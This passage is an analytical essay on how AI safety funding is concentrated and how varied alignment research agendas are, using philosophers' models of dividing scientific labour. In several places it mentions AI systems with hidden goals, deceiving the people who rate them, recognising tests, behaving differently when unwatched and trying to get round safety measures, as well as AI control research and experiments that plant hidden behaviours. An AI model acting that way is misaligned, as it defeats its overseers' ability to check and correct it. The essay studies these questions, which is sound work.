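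The funders also share a financial risk. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and his wife moved this stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the leading AI companies.

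Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to such a loss. If so, several funders could cut their grants at the same time, and having more funders would protect researchers less than one would expect from the effective number of funders. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

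But funders whose money comes from a common source do not all have the same opinions. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as off-switches and speed limits. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare, while Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research.

These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and what governments spend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project to fund independent research, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the project's total funding at more than £27 million. This is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. The project makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million in fields as different as economics, cryptography and cognitive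 science, so it may add more to the variety of research than its size suggests. But part of its money also comes from an AI company, OpenAI, which says that its contribution does not influence which projects get funded.

Some support is also tied to a particular method. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own service, Tinker, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits are useful to researchers who need such models, but not to a mathematician who wants a year to think.

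### How the work is spread over agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, is the most detailed recent map of the research itself. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, so it does not reflect the large grants of 2026. It sorts public papers and posts into agendas and lists each agenda's outputs. Adding up these lists gives 772 outputs under 74 agendas.

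The largest agenda, with 57 outputs, is attacking current models to see what they do. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, has 44. Tests of what models can do have 34, and reverse-engineering a model's internal workings has 33. Much smaller agendas include weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones and has 4 outputs, and "Scientist AI", which aims to build powerful models that do not act as agents and has 2.

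The field looks very diverse when outputs are counted by agenda, since no agenda accounts for more than 8 per cent of them and the effective number of agendas is about 42. But the reviewers also group the agendas under seven main headings, and by that count the outputs look more concentrated. Work on understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models makes up 29 per cent of outputs, interpretability (looking inside models) 26 per cent and evaluations 24 per cent. Theory makes up 8 per cent, as does work on groups of interacting AI systems, and the two remaining headings share 5 per cent.

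| How the outputs are grouped | Groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| By agenda | 74 | 42 |
| By main heading | 7 | 4.5 |
| By main heading, with the three largest merged | 5 | 1.6 |

The three largest headings could reasonably be merged, because researchers in all of them work mostly by running experiments on existing models, or kept separate, because an evaluation can reveal a danger that an interpretability tool misses. Every row uses the same data, so anyone who calls the field varied or narrow based on such a count has to explain which grouping they used and why.

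Counting outputs is also a poor way to estimate how many people work on each agenda. "Iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs, is the everyday work of the teams that prepare company models for release. The two agendas with that name have 18 outputs, about 2 per cent of the total, but the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people do this work. If, for illustration, another 500 people were divided equally among 50 other agendas, the effective number of agendas would be 3.9. A count of outputs would not show this concentration if iterative alignment still produced only about 2 per cent of them.

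The review excludes policy work, misuse and most research on restraining AI capabilities. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. According to the project's *Methodology* page, the same work can appear under several agendas. The list grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800, partly because the field had grown and partly because the reviewers looked harder. They also changed the categories, so one can't compare the effective number from year to year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also paid for the review, which is the main survey of what it funds.

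Counting people directly is not much easier. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many organisations and full-time staff work on AI safety, but one reader replied that it probably leaves out dozens of organisations that do at least some of this work.

Another way to look for gaps is to count agendas by the problem they address. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that does not resist correction or shutdown. This could mean that corrigibility is neglected, or that people divide work on values into smaller agendas, in which case the 6 agendas on corrigibility may have more researchers than the 24 on values.

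### What the agendas take for granted

The review's website also explains why each agenda might work, and these explanations show that some agendas share assumptions. One agenda, inoculation prompting, asks a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. Another, steering, alters a model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Any tally would count these as two agendas, but the entries *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025) list the same assumptions for both. Among these are that training will not produce a model with hidden goals of its own, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a "superficial feature" of a model.

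If a future model had hidden goals, both agendas could fail for that reason. But the reviewers wrote the matching lists and seem to have used one list for a whole family of agendas, so the match is not proof. A steering researcher might reject some of the assumptions, or think steering would still be useful without them.

Other agendas start from the opposite assumption. Researchers who work on AI control, which has 22 outputs in the review, suppose that AI systems are misaligned and trying to get round safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work from them. Control could therefore succeed in the situation where inoculation prompting and steering fail, so alignment research is not a monoculture, at least on the question of deception.

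All three may share a broader assumption, that AI will keep running on the same kind of computation as today. Supporters of High-Actuation Spaces, a small agenda with 7 outputs, point out that most alignment work takes this for granted. They argue that if later systems use a very different kind of computation, tools for reading and steering a model's internal states will not transfer. They want methods that do not depend on how the system computes.

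This is a clear example of a monoculture claim because it specifies both the shared assumption and how the failure would spread. How much the assumption matters depends on how likely AI is to move to a different kind of computation in time to matter. If the chance is 5 per cent, the shared assumption lowers the ceiling on the field's success only from 100 to 95 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the ceiling is 50 per cent, as in the example with two approaches. The tools might also transfer better than the agenda's supporters expect.

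### Too narrow, or sensibly focused?

Some funders of alignment research think it needs more variety. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it said that independent teams should be "testing diverse assumptions" and that some research should matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Business Today also quotes OpenAI's view that outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. This concern is about methods and assumptions, so more money for the popular agendas would not address it.

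The software company AE Studio has an agenda that the review calls the "Neglected Approaches" approach. Its researchers look for promising ideas that others have overlooked and build prototypes to test them. In a comment on the review, a representative of the agenda reported that the three outputs listed for it had correct links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The error hardly changes the counts, but it is a small example of how people who don't know an unusual agenda well can misdescribe it.

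In *The Flood*, Leicht complains more sharply about the groups that lobby for AI safety in Washington. He describes them as a handful of organisations "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking", with every incentive to protect their position. He expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find few options when they want to donate, and he recommends a portfolio of different groups. His argument is about political advocacy and does not show that laboratory research is narrow. But the same mechanism could operate in research, since a sudden inflow of money tends to go to organisations already large enough to spend it.

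Coefficient Giving's recent grants give some support to that concern. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. The foundation also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a pioneer of AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. It says it will keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to prioritise its most important bets.

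The same grants could also reflect sensible focus. Irving's organisation, Redwood and Epoch do quite different things, and a group may need this much money to become large enough to be effective. Coefficient Giving also argues that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which would make a lack of researchers a bigger problem than a lack of ideas. Most of its AI teams hedge across different views about when powerful AI will arrive, and one plans specifically for it to arrive within a few years.

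The foundation also makes decisions faster now. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This could increase variety, because an unusual proposal no longer has to satisfy a whole committee, and different pairs of people will make different mistakes. But it will do so only if those people disagree about what good research looks like. If they agree, they will select the same kind of work more quickly, as the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model does.

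In September 2026 the foundation also started a programme to fund new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the programme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The same post announces that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. People trained in another discipline are more likely to bring new methods than people who learned the field from its current leaders, but the largest funder is paying for this work too.

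Small funders can start projects that large funders later expand. In August 2023, four people who make grants through the platform Manifund provided $143,000 to launch Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Resolution is now the best-funded new organisation in the field. Manifund was raising money when it published this example and chose a success, so the example shows that a small grant can lead to much larger funding but not how often this happens.

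The number of people working on each approach is better evidence of how varied alignment research is than a list of research priorities, which can be long even if most researchers work on a few of its items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, covers the assessment of risks, including the risk of losing control of AI, and the specification, design and verification of trustworthy systems. The best available estimate of how researchers are distributed is the rough figure of more than 500 people working on iterative alignment.

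The evidence that funding is concentrated is strong, although the concentration seems to be falling. The evidence that a few agendas dominate depends on how one groups the agendas and whether one counts papers or people. There is a good case that many agendas share a method, experiments on current language models. Whether they would fail together is mostly a matter of judgement, but AI control disagrees with the agendas that assume honest models, which is a reason to doubt that all of them would.

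### Do AI tools narrow research?

Researchers increasingly use AI in their work, which could narrow a field even if its funders wanted variety. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

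The narrowing of topics is modest, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The study also covers the natural sciences, where scientists have mostly used AI to analyse data, so it is indirect evidence about alignment research done with today's AI agents.

The mechanism could still apply. AI agents can make rapid progress on tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as breaking a model's safeguards. They get much less feedback on tasks such as clarifying what it means for an agent to have a goal. Suppose two agendas have equal numbers of researchers and AI triples the output of one of them. That agenda will then produce 75 per cent of the results, and the effective number of agendas, measured by output, will fall from 2 to 1.6. The other agenda still produces as much as before, so nothing has been lost yet. The harm would come later, if students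 and funders moved to the more productive agenda and left the other without a critical mass.

AI can also make people's judgements more alike. If many groups ask the same model which ideas are promising, their errors will no longer be independent, just as several funders gain little from separate budgets if they all consult the same expert. One commenter on Chen's questions quoted an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude of the chance that AI companies would crash. The shallow review used AI to map the field, with mixed results. Its automated search had systematic omissions, and using a model to reorganise the categories to fit the papers gave results that "weren't very good". In the end, its team went through the links by hand. If researchers across the field relied on such a map without checking it, they could all overlook the same approaches.

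Alignment research has a further difficulty, because its tools are also the systems whose reliability is in question. Two otherwise unrelated agendas that both use AI agents to run their experiments share the assumption that the agents do the work honestly and well. Suppose two independent approaches each have a 40 per cent chance of success, which gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If both come to depend on an AI assistant that has a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and both fail if it is not, the chance of at least one success falls to 58 per cent. To be worth using in this example, the assistant would have to raise each approach's chance of success, when the assistant is trustworthy, from 40 to more than 46 per cent.

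## Do the models support spreading alignment funding?

The case for moving money from the leading agendas to neglected ones needs five premises:

1. More than one agenda has a real prospect of success.
2. The leading agendas are near saturation, so extra people would add more elsewhere.
3. Credit, hiring and funders' judgement pull people towards the same agendas, so the field will not correct the split by itself.
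4. The neglected agendas would not fail for the same reasons as the leading ones.
5. If an agenda succeeded, people would recognise this in time to use it.

People in this debate have rarely used philosophers' models. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) comes closest. It uses the Wright brothers as an example to argue that a community innovates when most researchers follow the evidence cautiously and a few pursue long shots, and it recommends that communities of AI systems also compete and reward divergence. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) is a simulation study that cites the same literature, including Wu's landscape model. Neither is about how to fund alignment research.

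People in the field make similar arguments informally, based more on intuition than calculation. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, called for agendas with "decorrelated failure modes". AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* suggests that the dominant agendas may be stuck on local maxima, and recommends trying a varied set of neglected ones. Nobody seems to have published an application of the formal models to alignment funding, so the applications and worked figures in this section are new inferences unless a source is named.

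### More than one agenda with a real chance

Few people in the field claim to have an approach that will probably work. Resolution, the research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, said at its launch that it knew of no approach to its goals that was highly likely to succeed alone. Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that it was "far from confident" that any existing technique would stay reliable as AI went far beyond human ability, so it asked for fundamental research as well as improvements to current methods.

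In Kitcher's model, dividing money among approaches can be best even when each will probably fail, because the optimum depends on the ratio between the two chances of success and not on their size. If the chemists' methods had ceilings of 0.05 and 0.03 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the planner would still put 55 of 100 people on the first and 45 on the second. If returns diminished at the same rate as before, she would put everyone on the first method only if it were almost 150 times as promising as the second.

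The objection is stronger if no existing agenda can succeed. Then no way of dividing people among them helps, and the field needs new agendas. In De Langhe's model, too, a community that works only on existing theories eventually stops making progress. A funder who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to fund the search for new agendas, but not to give every existing agenda a share.

The first premise is therefore fairly secure, although it rests on expert opinion. Concentrating funding would be right on these grounds alone only if the experts were wrong by a very large factor about the agendas' relative promise.

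### Are the leading agendas full?

Whether the models support spreading alignment funding depends on how much another researcher would add to a leading agenda. With diminishing returns, money should go to another agenda as soon as the next researcher would add more there, but if agendas need a critical mass, the leading one should be fully staffed first.

Funders' behaviour gives mixed evidence. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes a special focus on expanding the best-performing grantees. In the comments, one reader named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. A staff member at the foundation replied that some good organisations have funding gaps because they could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard for its next grant. Others are trying to diversify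 their funders, or are waiting for a grantmaker with time to investigate. Only the first of these reasons suggests diminishing returns, while the wait for investigation suggests that there are too few grantmakers.

Funders also make grants of very different sizes. The Alignment Project's first round divided about £27 million among 60 projects, an average of £450,000. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution up to $160 million. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs, and argues that the work requires "a critical mass of world-class researchers". Small grants make sense if the first few researchers add the most, or if they already belong to well-equipped university groups, while large grants make sense if a small, isolated group would achieve little.

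Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it has listed five broad research areas it might cover. If it divided its staff equally among the five, each group would have 8 to 16 people, which is probably enough for mathematical work by Kenna and Berche's estimates of critical mass. An agenda that produces two or three papers a year may have far fewer people. Spreading money over dozens of such agendas could leave all of them below critical mass, so a funder who wants variety may do better to choose a few neglected agendas and staff each properly.

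AI agents could change whether a field should spread its effort. In the earlier example of two approaches with ceilings of 0.4 and saturation points of 80, a field of 50 people should put everyone on one approach. If AI doubles everyone's output, the field works as though it had 100 people. An even split then gives 0.55 and concentrating gives 0.40, so splitting becomes the better policy.

This assumes that AI labour can replace human labour. Resolution, which plans to automate much of its research, accepts that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. If an agenda lacks that judgement, adding a thousand AI agents may not bring it much closer to saturation.

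Nobody has shown that the leading agendas already have so many researchers that another would add little. Iterative alignment is the best candidate, with an estimated 500 or more people, but that estimate doesn't measure how much one more would add.

### What draws people to the same agendas

Kitcher's prize-seekers avoid a crowded method because each has a smaller chance of winning there. Alignment researchers also need a salary, and few people decide who gets a grant. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, which is close to the Alignment Project's total budget.

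The field's social life may make these judgements more alike. Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnographic study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that community-building and research reinforce each other through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study as evidence of a possible monoculture. But a researcher in the forum discussion *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* disputed that description, having entered the field despite disliking the approach of its best-known early organisations.

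Open Philanthropy's call for proposals is more direct evidence of how a funder's knowledge can narrow research. The foundation listed 21 areas and warned that they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked eight as favourites and set a high standard for proposals in three. One of those three was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, even though the foundation thought that every approach then under discussion might be inadequate.

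These grantmakers resemble the experts in Avin's simulations, who can judge only projects similar to those that scientists have already tried. Avin's results would support choosing by lottery among some of the unfamiliar proposals. But a high bar for new approaches may be reasonable if most are poor and each takes a long time to assess. The foundation also wanted to diversify interpretability research beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied method.

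Grantmakers also say that some areas are neglected because few good people apply to work on them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) blamed gaps in what Coefficient Giving and other funders support mainly on a lack of promising applications. Favaloro, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, was somewhat surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. The forum post *More academic diversity in alignment* reports that two programmes struggled to find people from a broad range of academic backgrounds.

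This is a serious objection, because money can't staff an agenda that nobody wants to work on. But funders affect the supply of applicants. Kitcher's critical-mass trap shows how an agenda could attract nobody even if many people would join an existing group. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also suggests that a broad call can find more people. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. We don't know how many of the rejected proposals were good, but the winners included economists, physicists and computer scientists.

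Some funders deliberately go against the crowd. The Alignment Project focused its research agenda on areas it believes the safety community underrates, and Manifund's grantmakers make independent decisions, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient Giving has also moved towards identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. This can free a group from the critical-mass trap, but it also gives more influence to the foundation's view of what is missing.

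These correction efforts require knowing where people already work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, or of which ideas people had abandoned and why. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists also chose badly when they could see only a small part of their field. Better surveys of current work might therefore improve how researchers divide their effort, even if no funder changed its priorities.

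### Research inside companies

A philanthropist should take into account the researchers whom AI companies already employ. Suppose companies have put 60 people on the more promising of the chemists' two methods, and a philanthropist can pay for another 40. If she ignores the companies and divides her 40 people by Kitcher's formula, she puts 25 on the more promising method and 15 on the other, and the community's chance of success is 0.65. If she puts all 40 on the less promising method, the chance is 0.73. She does better by funding only that method, even though she agrees with the companies about which one is better.

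Companies have reasons to concentrate on particular kinds of work. They need to make their current products safe and reliable, and they have the models and computing power to study them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies are especially well placed to do research that needs frontier models, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful work. This supports dividing the work according to what each group does best. Kitcher's model omits such differences because it treats researchers as interchangeable.

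Resolution goes further, claiming that most safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly empirical ones. It thinks someone who joins a company to try another approach will struggle to avoid being drawn into more urgent work. *The case for independent AI safety funding* similarly argues that companies neglect alignment theory and interpretability research on small models, and that they later adopted some methods that academics and small non-profits explored first. Both arguments come from organisations seeking support for themselves, so the claims need more evidence than the organisations provide.

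But work inside a company counts fully only if others can use it. A company may keep a successful technique private, or publish the result without enough detail for others to check it. A philanthropist who wants every AI developer to have the technique may then have to fund some of the same research again. Unpublished work also makes it harder to know which agendas are crowded. So company research gives outsiders a reason to work on different things, but that reason is weaker when companies share less.

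### Failing for different reasons

OpenAI hopes that outside researchers will do "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods fail. Kitcher's model doesn't include whether approaches would fail for related reasons. Neither do the landscape models, where two approaches can be far apart and still depend on the same mistaken assumption. The local maxima AE Studio describes are a reason to look elsewhere, but because of such shared assumptions, a distant agenda could still fail for the same reasons as current ones.

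Open Philanthropy argued that most techniques that might make early powerful AI safe rely on the AI being unable to "completely outsmart us" and too short-sighted to pursue long-term aims. A capable system could, for example, deceive the people who rate its answers or recognise when they are testing it. Funding another technique that relies on the same assumptions would add little protection against such a system, even if few people had worked on that technique.

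Nobody knows all the ways an agenda could fail, so two teams may agree that their methods differ and overlook an assumption they share. Resolution wants to pursue several theoretical and empirical bets, which look more varied than a set of experiments on current models. But it also wants the bets to share staff, security and automated research tools, so a mistake in those tools could affect every bet.

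But a neglected agenda doesn't have to be completely independent of the leading ones to be useful. It raises the overall chance of success by the chance that the leading agendas all fail, multiplied by its own chance of success in that case. If the leading agendas together have a 50 per cent chance of success, and a neglected one would work in a tenth of the cases where they fail, it adds 5 percentage points. The same money spent on the leading agendas would have to raise their combined chance to 55 per cent to do as well.

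A grantmaker could therefore ask applicants to describe a situation in which their approach would work after the leading ones had failed. If an applicant can't, the project may still be good, but it would provide little insurance against those failures. This question would be more informative than asking whether an approach is new, though applicants would still be giving a judgement and would have an incentive to exaggerate.

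### Recognising a success

Alignment has no test like the one that lets Kitcher's chemists recognise a correct structure. An AI system may behave well in every experiment but differently when it has more power or believes nobody is watching. Resolution describes distinguishing apparent from real progress as crucial, because AI agents could produce a lot of both.

This affects the choice between dividing a field and concentrating it. In the example with ceilings of 0.4 and saturation points of 80, a field of 120 has a 0.40 chance of success if it concentrates and 0.68 if it divides evenly. But if the field divides, someone must choose which agenda's method to use. If both look equally good, they would pick the working one only half the time, which reduces the chance of a useful success to 0.34. Dividing is better only if people would choose correctly more than about 59 per cent of the time.

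The comparison is slightly unfair to a divided field, because a field that concentrates on one method also needs to know whether that method has worked. Otherwise, developers may use it when they should stop. But a divided field must also choose between rival methods, so a poor test can remove an advantage that Kitcher assumes in his calculation.

Better tests can restore it. In this example, raising the chance of a correct choice from 60 to 80 per cent adds 13 or 14 percentage points to the divided field's chance of a useful success. Paying for independent tests might therefore be worth more than adding another small agenda, because good tests help people choose among all the agendas. Open Philanthropy's favourites included experiments that plant hidden behaviours in models and check whether standard alignment techniques can find or remove them. It also wanted to fund benchmarks for comparing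 interpretability methods.

There are other ways to reduce the problem. Resolution hopes that combining theory and experiments will give researchers two different filters for false progress, although it warns that its proofs will cover only simplified cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose attempts to break their own methods, so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Neither would provide Kitcher's clear sign of success, but they could still help a field choose better than a coin toss, which is all the example requires.

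Credit is also less useful when success is hard to recognise. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that science keeps disagreement alive by giving successful contrarians extra credit. In alignment, a contrarian may die, retire or run out of money before anyone can tell she was right. Until there are better tests of whether an agenda has succeeded, a funder who wants people to pursue unpopular ones probably has to pay them to try, rather than rely on rewards for success.

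### When time is short

Resolution considers superintelligence possible within the next few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert estimate for artificial general intelligence is 2050, if it arrives this century. Short timelines make quick agreement more valuable, and the benefits of slow communication in Zollman's networks can take hundreds of rounds to appear.

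People in the field draw opposite conclusions from this. Kidd listed short timelines as a reason to run more alignment research in parallel, because existing teams might not have time to try one thing after another. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that if the field needs to become ten times larger every two years, existing organisations probably can't expand fast enough, and that new ones would also diversify the field's bets. Resolution instead wants several lines of research in a single organisation, because separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have very few exchanges in a few years.

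These positions conflict less than they appear to, because researchers can divide their work among agendas and still share their results. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy while keeping their groups in close contact. This resembles Jonard and colleagues' suggestion of groups with close connections among their members and fewer links to other groups. But one person oversees Resolution's research directors and one foundation provides all its initial money, so a mistake by either could affect every group.

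With diminishing returns and a big enough field, even a large discount for slowness changes the best split only a little. Suppose the neglected method in the chemists' example has only an even chance of being ready before a deadline. That halves its ceiling from 0.3 to 0.15, but the planner's best split moves only from 55 and 45 people to 62 and 38.

The time left matters more when an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers. If a neglected agenda needs two years to recruit and train enough people, and the deadline is in two years, funding it now may achieve nothing. The same agenda could be a good investment if the deadline is ten years away. Since nobody knows which is the case, a funder can divide its money between work that might be useful soon and work that would be useful only if there is more time. It should avoid giving a slow agenda a small, short grant, because the money would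 run out before the work produced results.

### Rivals or parts of one solution?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agendas are rivals, so one success would be enough. Resolution argues that many are complements. It suggests that learning theory, the study of how models develop during training, could reveal when researchers should intervene. But learning theory can't tell them what behaviour to aim for. Methods for supervising powerful systems might provide that. One such method is debate, where AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Debate's developers also need learning theory, because even if an honest outcome would be stable, the method is useless if ordinary training never reaches that outcome.

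Kitcher adds the two methods' chances because either could find the molecule's structure. If a solution needs both of two independent parts, their chances multiply. With diminishing returns, the community's chance of success is then

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) × p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The ceilings p₁ and p₂ affect the chance of success but not the best split. As long as k is the same for both parts, half the researchers should work on each, even if one part is much more promising. With the chemists' figures, an even split of 100 people gives a 0.13 chance of success, and putting everyone on one part gives zero.

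This also changes the advice for small fields. With the S-shaped curve and a saturation point of 80, a field of 50 researchers should concentrate on one of two rival agendas. If the agendas are parts of one solution, the field should split its researchers evenly between them, although with ceilings of 0.4 its chance of success would be less than 1 per cent. Such a field needs more people, or an approach that can work alone.

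Complements therefore give a strong reason to spread people out, but a different one from insurance. Funding a second rival approach helps if the first one fails. Complements are all needed for the solution to work, so the more of them it requires, the harder it is to achieve. A funder who calls a collection of agendas a diversified portfolio should be clear whether they are rivals or complements, since a portfolio of ten necessary parts could fail because of one.

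Many cases probably lie in between. Resolution expects that when two areas each succeed only in part, one can sometimes supply what the other lacks, so that neither has to succeed as fully. Similarly, if one safeguard in an AI system catches what another misses, a developer can use both without having to pick the better one, which makes the lack of an agreed test less damaging. Coefficient Giving compares the institutions it wants to fund with those of aviation, where certification authorities and incident investigators both help to keep passengers safe, so it would make little sense to fund only the one more likely to succeed.

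The examples from alignment are still mostly expectations. Resolution is making a case for its own organisation, and partial results might not be enough to fill the gaps. But the best split depends so much on whether agendas are rivals or complements that a funder should try to decide this before estimating which agenda is most promising.

### Which way each fact pushes

| Fact about the field | Direction | Model that supports it | How well the fact is known |
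|---|---|---|---|
| No agenda is highly likely to succeed alone | Spread, unless one is far more promising than the rest | Kitcher, with diminishing returns | Common expert opinion; nobody can measure the odds |
| Many agendas are very small | Concentrate on fewer, larger groups | Kitcher, with a critical mass | Output is roughly known; the critical mass is not |
| AI agents add research labour | Spread, if more labour brings agendas near saturation | Kitcher, with a critical mass | The growth is clear; how far it replaces human judgement is not |
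| A few dozen people make most of the grants | Spread, with more independent judges or some lotteries | Avin's funding simulations | One grantmaker's estimate |
| Company researchers crowd into work on current models | Spread, for funders outside the companies | Kitcher, counting company staff | Rough estimates; some work is unpublished |
| Neglected areas attract few strong proposals | Concentrate for now, or pay to start whole groups | Kitcher's critical-mass trap | Several funders report it; one broad call drew many applicants |
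| Many techniques may fail if AI can outsmart people | Spread to approaches without that weakness | Probability of joint failure; not in Kitcher's model | A plausible argument that nobody can yet test fully |
| The field has no agreed test of success | Concentrate, or pay for better tests first | Kitcher, with a chance of choosing wrongly | Well established |
| Powerful AI may arrive within a few years | Concentrate if a dispute would use up the time; otherwise a small change | Kitcher on rival theories; Zollman on slow agreement | Forecasts differ by decades |
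| Some agendas may each supply part of a solution | Spread, with frequent exchange of results | Kitcher, with chances multiplied | Plausible examples, little proof |
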